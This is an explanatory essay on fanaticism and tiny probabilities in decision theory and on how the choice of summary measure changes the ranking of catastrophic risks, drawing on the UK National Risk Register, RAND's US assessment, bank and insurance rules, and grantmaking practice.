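Fanaticism is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any moderate gain or loss that is certain. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that almost certainly kills the drinker but has a one in a billion chance of giving a happy life of a trillion years. The drinker's expected lifespan is 1,000 years, so someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would drink it.

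In Bostrom's 2009 story "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make up for the low probability. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

One reply is that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promise grows, but this leaves open what to do when the probability really is tiny and not zero. Wilkinson therefore uses a case without a mugger, which he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or spend it on research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the research is better, even if the chance of success is one in 10^100.

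He accepts that this seems wrong but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason not to trust the feeling that a 1% risk is negligible. They are weaker evidence against intuitions about a chance of one in 10^100, because the experiments tested nothing so improbable.

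### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with 99.9% probability, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with 99.8% probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises 9.99-fold.

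After 693 exchanges, the ticket will probably fail, and after 50,000 its chance of working is less than one in 10^21. Each exchange looked worth making, but together they have replaced a certain year of life with almost certain immediate death.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to rank such prospects must have at least one of these features:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. The theory will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
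- **Timidity.** At some point, the theory allows someone to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, in order to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** The theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

If a theory is never timid, a large enough increase in payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A series of these trades can take the probability from certainty to any small figure above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the series is better than the first, so the theory is fanatical.

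The same choice arises for losses. A fanatic would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. A timid person would sometimes reject a deal that greatly reduced the suffering because it made some suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible.

### Ancient history and endless gambles

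Wilkinson has a further argument against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose a donor would rather save one life for certain than take a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. The donor judges actions by the total value of the world's history, including events long ago in the Indus Valley, and is very unsure how good or bad those events were. Suppose the donor's probability distribution for their value is a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a scale of a million lives.

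Saving one life adds 0.32 in a million to the chance that the world's total value will be at least zero. The gamble adds 0.5 in a million, because it succeeds one time in a million and the total would otherwise be below zero half the time. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also gives a better chance of reaching any other level of value. It is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle that even many opponents of fanaticism accept.

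The result depends on the donor's uncertainty having a fat tail. If that uncertainty followed a bell curve, saving the life would do more than the gamble to raise the chance that the world's value exceeds certain very low thresholds.

If the donor could learn exactly how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, the uncertainty would be gone and the donor would again prefer to save one life, whatever the answer. The donor therefore has to choose the gamble now, knowing that any answer would reverse the decision. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

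But fanatics face a similar inconsistency. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of a quarter, 8 with a probability of an eighth, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The payoffs have a fat tail with an exponent of 1. Yet every actual payoff is finite, so someone who ranks the gamble by its expected value would always exchange any winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble like this for any fanatical theory, even one that doesn't use expected values.

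They also argue that fanatics would value any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. They imagine a future society that is almost certain that infinite goods are impossible and must choose between building a utopia and searching for such goods. A society of fanatics would spend nearly everything on the search and continue until it was completely certain of failure.

Expected value may also be undefined, as it is for a Cauchy distribution, which has fat tails in both directions. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of the future. A theory that relied on expected value alone would then never rank one real option above another. Weitzman's model has a similar problem when every policy has an infinite expected loss.

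The difficulty remains when we are uncertain which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone gives any credence to a fanatical theory and combines the rival theories by expected utility, their preferences will be fanatical too, because an unlimited amount plus limited amounts is still unlimited. They suggest this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

These arguments show that calling a conclusion fanatical does not refute it. But fanaticism also conflicts with very plausible principles, so nobody has to accept a conclusion just because the expected-value calculation supports it.

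### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero and then maximising expected utility. He called this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. One of his arguments is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with a one in a trillion chance. Wilkinson replies that this argument is more convincing for decisions about one's own life than for moral decisions, because the moral value of the world depends on the choices of a vast number of people.

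The cutoff is hard to choose. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that cutoff, a one in 9,999 chance of extinction counts as 800,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,001 chance counts as none. A chance just above the cutoff also still outweighs any certain good if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any cutoff would exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

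A cutoff can also make people indifferent to a risk they could avoid at no extra cost. Suppose two vaccines are identical except that one has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. Someone who ignores that chance would rate them equally. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* discusses using the neglected outcomes to break ties, which would favour the safer vaccine. But if the dangerous vaccine cost a penny less, there would be no tie to break. Someone who excludes small risks will also not distinguish between a small risk and a much smaller one, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*.

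The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,000 different ways for a pandemic to kill a billion people, each with a chance of 0.005%. Together they have a chance of up to 5%, but someone who applied Buffon's cutoff to each one separately would ignore them all. Dividing a risk into years can have the same effect. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, which is well above the cutoff, but spread evenly over 78 years it is about one in 20,000 a year, which is below the cutoff.

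Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of a distribution except to break ties. Its verdicts no longer depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes, but it discards the part of a fat-tailed distribution that contributes most to the mean. For the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, ignoring the worst 0.01% of losses removes about 43% of the expected harm. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with the context does not help.

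Many negligible risks can also add up to a large one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates this with seatbelts. If the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is one in 100 and a person makes 40,000 trips, the average risk per trip is one in 4 million. Someone who ignored that risk on every trip would never wear a seatbelt. The philosopher Pruss (2022) therefore proposes applying the cutoff to whole policies instead of single decisions.

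It is then unclear which decisions belong to the same policy. In the earlier example, each $1 million grant reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10 million. If every funder used Buffon's cutoff and considered only its own grant, nobody would pay for a programme that could halve a 1% risk. To avoid this, funders have to consider their combined effect, even though none controls the others' decisions.

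Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the most important consequences of our actions are those in the far future. The grants illustrate one reason, which is that their combined reduction in risk may be well above the cutoff. Considering choices together doesn't necessarily bring back Pascal's mugging. If each of 1,000 muggers has a one in 10^15 chance of keeping his promise, the chance that any of them does is only about one in a trillion.

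### Limits on value

Someone could keep the first premise and reject the second by setting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas show that, for anyone who maximises expected value, this is the only way to avoid fanaticism. Without a limit, a good enough outcome can always make up for a small probability, however small.

Suppose the value of a history with N lives is N/(N + 100 billion), which approaches 1 as N grows. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If astronomers discovered a civilisation in another galaxy that had contained 900 billion more good lives, an extra life on Earth would become about 30 times less valuable, even though nothing on Earth had changed. The most we could do for people now living in poverty would also be worth less.

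A limit can also produce extreme caution. If 10 billion years of happy life came very close to the limit, a person expecting that much should turn down a coin toss that would give them 10^80 years if they won but add one second of misery if they lost. A limit can also still favor some strange bets on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose history seems to have been almost perfect. Benefiting everyone now alive would add very little value, because the total is already close to the limit. It might therefore be better to choose an action that would help just a few people, and would help them only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past were true.

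Putting an upper limit on the harm assigned to a disaster is even harder to defend. Suppose the harm of D deaths is D/(D + 100 million), which is always below 1. One billion certain deaths then have a harm of 0.91, while a 50% chance that everyone dies has an expected harm of 0.49. A government using this formula would accept a 50% chance that everyone dies to avoid the certain loss of one billion people.

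If the value of the future has an upper limit, the weight that small chances of enormous losses should get depends on where that limit is, as with bounded marginal utility in climate economics. But a limit doesn't make a 1% risk of extinction negligible, because extinction could still destroy most of the value that humanity could ever achieve.

### Risk aversion

Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Standard expected utility theory explains this preference by assuming that each additional life saved adds less utility than the last. That assumption avoids fanaticism only if the added utility shrinks fast enough that total utility has an upper limit, which brings back the problems of limited value.

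The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative that adjusts the weight of probabilities instead. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p². With a 99% chance of survival, r(p) is 0.98, so a 1% chance of extinction gets a weight of about 2%. This choice of r roughly doubles the weight of any small risk of the worst outcome.

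It greatly reduces the weight of a small chance of the best outcome. For instance, a one in a million chance of a gain over the status quo gets a weight of one in a trillion. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't prevent fanaticism, since a gain a million times larger would make up for the difference. Only a limit on utility, or a rule that gives small probabilities no weight or almost none, would prevent fanaticism.

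In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that risk aversion can be a reason to spend less on preventing extinction, although it usually seems to be a reason to spend more. This is because a long future might contain great suffering. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth −10. The expected value of survival is 4. With the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is −10 + 0.49 × 20, or −0.2, which makes extinction slightly better.

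The reversal depends on how likely and how bad the terrible futures are. If the good and bad futures are equally extreme, a person using r(p) = p² prefers survival only if the chance of a good future is above 71%, while the threshold for someone maximising expected value is 50%. If the bad future is worth −1 instead of −10, the risk-averse person's threshold falls to about 30%. Risk aversion therefore supports preventing extinction only when combined with a fairly optimistic view of the future.

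### Precautionary rules

Some decision rules give priority to the worst outcomes without multiplying them by their probabilities. The simplest is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. Maximin also can't be used to choose between options that have the same worst case. Spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere could cause a catastrophe if the spraying suddenly stopped, and not spraying could cause one through extreme warming. If the worst case is extinction either way, the two options rank equally under maximin, even if one is a thousand times more likely to lead to extinction.

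The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against every action that might cause serious harm also prohibits many of the measures meant to prevent harm, so it can forbid both an action and its opposite. Banning nuclear power, for example, could increase the use of coal.

Sunstein has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Regulators should take special care to prevent the worst outcomes, even if they can't reliably estimate the probabilities, but they should also consider the cost of precautions and any new dangers these create. Considering both makes the principle more usable, but regulators still can't use it to choose between spraying and not spraying if either might be catastrophic. They would have to judge, at least roughly, which catastrophe is more likely.

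Taleb and colleagues propose a ban limited to actions that could cause irreversible, system-wide ruin. They say this "non-naive" version avoids paralysis because ordinary cost-benefit analysis still applies to local and recoverable harm. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they think could do global damage, but they consider the potential harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

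The argument that small risks of ruin add up with repeated exposure is sound if the risk stays the same, but the total risk can remain small if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk were 1% this century and halved every century after that, the total risk over all time would be less than 2%.

The ban also assumes that a safe alternative exists. If genetically modified crops might prevent a famine that could lead to a world war, growing them and banning them might both carry some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so the expected harm would be infinite either way and could not be used to choose between them. They say that some risks have a probability of practically zero, since life has survived natural variation for billions of years. But deciding which other risks are small enough to treat the same way requires a cutoff, which has the same problems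 as Monton's.

The rule could instead be to choose whichever option has the lowest probability of ruin. Reducing that probability by one in 10^20 would then justify any number of certain deaths short of ruin. When the loss is finite, a rule meant to replace expected value would give small probabilities even more weight than expected value does.

Weitzman's approach to climate change is precautionary in a different way. It keeps expected utility but requires society to decide how much it would pay to avoid losing civilisation. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, defends this as a way to make catastrophic risks explicit, but recognises that the figure is ethically hard to set. For example, it is unclear whether the value of civilisation is just the sum of the values of the lives in it.

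## How the choice of summary changes which risks come first

A government or foundation that cannot deal with every possible catastrophe at once has to put them in some order, and that order can depend on how it summarises each one. Suppose three risks threaten the world over the same period:

- **Risk A** has a 60% chance of killing 10 million people.
- **Risk B** has a 1% chance of killing 1 billion.
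- **Risk C** has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion.

If a risk does not materialise, it kills nobody.

| Summary | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 10 million | 0 | 0 | A |
| Chance of killing at least 10% of humanity | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | B |
| Expected deaths | 6 million | 10 million | 8 million | B |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | 10 million | 1 billion | 800 million | B |
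| Average of the worst 0.1% of cases | 10 million | 1 billion | 8 billion | C |

By median deaths, A comes first, although its expected toll is the smallest of the three. The two averages at the bottom are expected shortfalls. C happens in only a tenth of its worst 1% of cases, so its average over them is 800 million deaths. As the fraction shrinks, B's average stays at 1 billion while C's grows, and C overtakes B once the fraction is below 0.8%. B therefore comes first when the average covers the worst 1% of cases, and C comes first when it covers the worst 0.5%.

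All these figures count only people alive today. If we also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, C has the highest expected loss once there are more than 2 billion of them. Most estimates are far larger. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, cites the philosopher William MacAskill's figure of perhaps 80 trillion. The expected loss from C would then be 80 billion lives, 8,000 times B's 10 million.

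But that comparison assumes the survivors of B would recover. B is ten times as likely as C, so if more than about one in ten catastrophes like B led to a permanent collapse, B would come first again. Nobody knows what that share is. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in current understanding of how humanity recovers from catastrophes, and low confidence in that of how a catastrophe might cause civilisation to collapse.

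A decision-maker who ignores all chances below 0.5% would drop C from the list, however many lives are at stake. This kind of rule has its own problems.

### An error of a factor of three

The AI experts' median forecast of extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament was about eight times the superforecasters', so an error of a factor of three in C's probability would not be surprising. It would often change the order:

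| Summary | C at 0.033% | C at 0.1% | C at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Average of the worst 1% | B, C, A | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Expected deaths, ignoring chances below 0.5% | B, A | B, A | B, A |

C ranks second by expected deaths only if its probability is between 0.075% and 0.125%. No panel can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely. The last two rankings in the table are stable, but only because one depends almost entirely on the size of the worst outcome and the other leaves C out.

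An error in A's probability can do much less. Even if A were certain, its expected toll would only equal B's.

Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of C is equally likely to be 0.033%, 0.1% or 0.3%. The median is 0.1%, which leaves C second. The mean is 0.144%, which gives 11.6 million expected deaths and puts C first. The analyst's uncertainty is therefore enough to change the order, without any new reason to think C is more likely.

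### The UK National Risk Register

The British government publishes a shortened version of its classified assessment of national risks. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July. Officials describe most of its 95 entries by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The purpose is to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

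Officials estimate the chance that each scenario will happen at least once, within two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. They then place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives these bands for likelihood and deaths:

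| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

Each step multiplies the likelihood or the deaths by about five, so adding the two scores ranks risks roughly by expected deaths, up to 1,000 deaths. Above that, the death score stops rising.

If A, B and C killed the same share of people in every country, the UK would lose about 86,000, 8.6 million and 69 million people respectively. All three would score 5 for deaths, so only their likelihoods would separate them, and A would come first and C last. If the scale had higher bands, each starting at five times the deaths of the one before, A would score 7 for deaths, B 10 and C 11. Adding the likelihood scores would then give 12 for A, 12 or 13 for B and 12 for C, which would reflect the small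 differences in their expected deaths much more closely.

Pandemics show how widely death tolls can vary within the top band. An older assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, assumed that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people in the UK. For the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office used a respiratory disease that kills 2.5% of cases. If half the population fell ill, as the 2026 scenario assumes, such a disease would kill about 860,000 people. It would get the same score for deaths as a pathogen ten times as lethal or an accident that killed 1,001 people.

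Whether a rare extreme appears depends partly on how officials divide up the risks. The lowest likelihood band can include a separate entry with a 0.1% chance. But suppose A, B and C were three possible severities of one pandemic, with 24 million expected deaths between them. Officials would leave out a third of those deaths if they excluded the extinction scenario as highly unlikely, and three quarters if they planned only for the scenario with 10 million deaths. The 2025 edition includes extra scenarios for a risk when the impacts or the planning would differ substantially, which can bring some of the omitted deaths back into the assessment.

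The 2025 edition also groups the most sensitive risks and plots their average score. Because the scales are logarithmic, an average score behaves like a geometric mean. For example, an attack with a 0.1% chance scores 1 for likelihood, and one with a 30% chance scores 5. Their average score is 3, which represents a chance of 1% to 5%, but their average chance is 15%.

Officials assess climate change, AI and other long-term problems by a separate method, so these have no positions on the grid, although they can affect the scores of other risks. The scores mainly reflect harm within the UK.

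For each scenario, the register records only one point on the survival function, a chosen severity and the chance of it. That is reasonable for emergency planning. The government uses the scenarios to prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties and power cuts, and hospitals cannot prepare for an event that kills everyone. But the grid is a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing the very worst outcomes, because it omits the differences between them.

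### The US assessment

Pielke (2024) reports in *Global Existential Risks* that a US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines the risks it covers by their extreme outcomes. Existential risk is the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years.

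RAND's report was the first such assessment. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues sort deaths into four bands: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. B and C would both fall in the top band, although the report covers extinction separately. The researchers also consider damage to ecosystems, social breakdown and the loss of human capabilities, because an event that kills relatively few people could still stop a society from functioning.

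The likelihood estimates vary greatly in quality. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supereruption at about one in 15,000, or 0.2% over 30 years, which is twice the chance of C. Asteroids about 3 kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, strike about once every 10 million years. They report estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They describe the likelihood of a catastrophe enabled by AI as deeply uncertain and give no figure.

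Their summary charts the hazards by geographic extent and quality of evidence, rather than combining likelihoods and deaths into expected deaths. They advise governments to make plans where the evidence is adequate and to fund research or adaptable strategies where it is not. A, B and C are all global, so their positions on the chart would depend on the quality of the evidence for each, which the example does not specify.

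Willis and colleagues chose this approach partly because they wanted a framework that people who disagree about ethics could accept. They describe the utilitarian case for giving great weight to unlikely extinctions, and the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that this would subject people now to a "dictatorship of future generations". Their framework shows the worst outcomes without inventing a probability for AI. But a government dividing a budget among the six hazards still has to weigh them against each other, and a chart that treats the strength of the evidence and the severity of the danger separately gives it little help.

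### Expected shortfall in bank and insurance rules

Banks that use their own models to measure market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, used to calculate value at risk at the 1% level, which is the loss exceeded in only 1% of cases. Under the Basel Committee's international standard, they now calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

The choice between value at risk and expected shortfall hardly matters on a bell curve, because both are about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. On a Pareto curve with a tail exponent of 1.1, the expected shortfall is 4.8 times the value at risk, but with an exponent of 3 it is only 1.1 times.

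Insurance regulators use different summaries of risk. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer should hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.5% probability. Switzerland's solvency test instead uses the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. By the European measure, A has a loss of 10 million, B 1 billion and C zero, and C would stay at zero until its chance passed 0.5%. By the Swiss measure, C has a loss of 800 million, not far below B's.

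Expected shortfall reflects the size of the worst losses but ignores how often ordinary losses occur. This suits a regulator who wants a company to survive a bad year, but it is less suitable for comparing risks to life, because deaths from frequent disasters count too. It also requires a credible estimate of the tail.

### When the record contains the wrong attackers

Estimating such a tail is especially hard when people cause the losses deliberately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is a theoretical paper by two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. They consider banks and other firms that rely on AI agents, systems that take actions such as making trades. If many agents use the same underlying model, a single fault or attack can affect them all at once. Adding agents then does not spread the risk, and the expected shortfall per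 agent stays above a minimum however many there are.

They argue that the record of cyberattacks provides almost no evidence about a loss on this scale. Most recorded attackers are criminals who want money, and criminals usually prefer poorly defended targets to a shared system whose failure would bring an intense police response. A hostile state or someone who wants disruption may be much less deterred by that response. Such attackers are rare and hardly affect the typical loss, but they can cause the worst losses.

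A longer record would not necessarily help. Suppose an attack on the shared model costs $50 million more than an attack on one firm, and brings the attacker an extra $100,000 for each agent that uses the model. Attacking the model is then more profitable only if more than 500 agents use it. If there have never been more than 400, even a century of data may contain no such attack, and an average of past losses would not show what would happen at 600. The attacks would be missing because attackers had no financial reason to launch them, whereas the short records in the earlier examples missed rare events by chance.

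That is a good reason to expect estimates based on past incidents to be too low when firms become more dependent on one model. But it doesn't measure the shortfall, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their own numbers are illustrative. Their claim that the record is "systematically uninformative" should not be extended to other kinds of data, which can help analysts estimate how large a loss could be. They cite an estimate by Eisenbach and colleagues that an attack on the five most active US banks would affect about a third of the payment network by value. Analysts can measure that kind of concentration before an attack.

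### What the next billion dollars would change

A risk's size does not settle how much to spend on it, because some large risks are very hard to reduce. The number of deaths that extra money prevents is the expected toll multiplied by the share of the risk that the money removes. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on one of the three risks, with these invented effects:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Share of the risk removed | Deaths prevented |
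|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 5% | 300,000 |
| B | 10 million | 2% | 200,000 |
| C | 8 million | 1% | 80,000 |

A now comes first even though its expected toll is the smallest. If the same money could halve C, it would prevent 4 million deaths and C would come first by a wide margin. If nothing could reduce C, it would be right to spend nothing on reducing it, however large it was.

Counting future generations makes the calculation much less sensitive to such differences. With 80 trillion future lives at stake, C would match A's 300,000 if the money removed 0.0004% of the risk.

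Supervolcanoes are the clearest real example of a tail risk that nobody can yet make less likely. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. Engineers could perhaps deflect an asteroid if they detected it early enough, although the methods are still experimental. That difference alone doesn't justify giving asteroids priority, because a supereruption is more than 600 times as likely as a large asteroid impact, and governments could still save lives through warnings, evacuations and replacement supplies. If both disasters threatened the same number of people, measures that cut deaths from a supereruption by 1% would prevent about 13 times as many expected deaths as a system that stopped half of large asteroids.

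Returns also change as spending grows. The first asteroid-hunting telescope finds more dangerous asteroids than the tenth, so the next billion may be best spent differently from the previous one. The superforecasters' support for extra spending on AI may reflect the same reasoning. When the order of the risks depends on a very uncertain probability, as it does for C, research that reduces that uncertainty may be worth more than spending on any of the three risks.

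### How large grantmakers compare catastrophes

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long compared fields by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. One way to make these terms precise is to define importance as the expected harm, tractability as the share of that harm that a 1% increase in resources would remove, and neglectedness as the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm that an extra dollar would remove.

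Suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on A and $100 million on C, and a 1% increase in spending removes 0.01% of either risk. An extra $10 million would increase spending on A by 0.1% and prevent 60 deaths, or increase spending on C by 10% and prevent 8,000. Nearly all of the difference arises because C receives so much less money to begin with. But the assumption that a 1% increase removes the same share of both risks may not hold, because people may have neglected C for lack of promising ideas for reducing it.

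In principle, this method keeps the mean. But funders often judge the three factors roughly instead of estimating a whole distribution of harm, so a fat tail counts only to the extent that they allow for it when judging importance.

Open Philanthropy has also limited how far a single calculation can decide its budget. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, argued for worldview diversification, or setting aside substantial sums for each of several plausible moral outlooks. A funder following this approach might reserve one share for helping people alive today and another for protecting future generations. C could then receive the second share but not the first, even if its expected value was thousands of times greater when future lives counted. A threefold error in C's probability would also move less money. However, the funder has to choose the shares by judgment, and that choice may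 affect the result more than any estimate of risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's long-term survival, asks several evaluators how valuable it would be to give each applicant successive amounts of money. A computer then uses these valuations to simulate how the evaluators would divide the budget. The process tends to favour projects that at least one evaluator strongly supports over projects that all of them mildly like. A project against C could therefore win a grant even if most evaluators gave it no value, whereas a panel that ranked projects by median score would reject it. The process also makes it easier for a project to be funded because of one evaluator's mistake.
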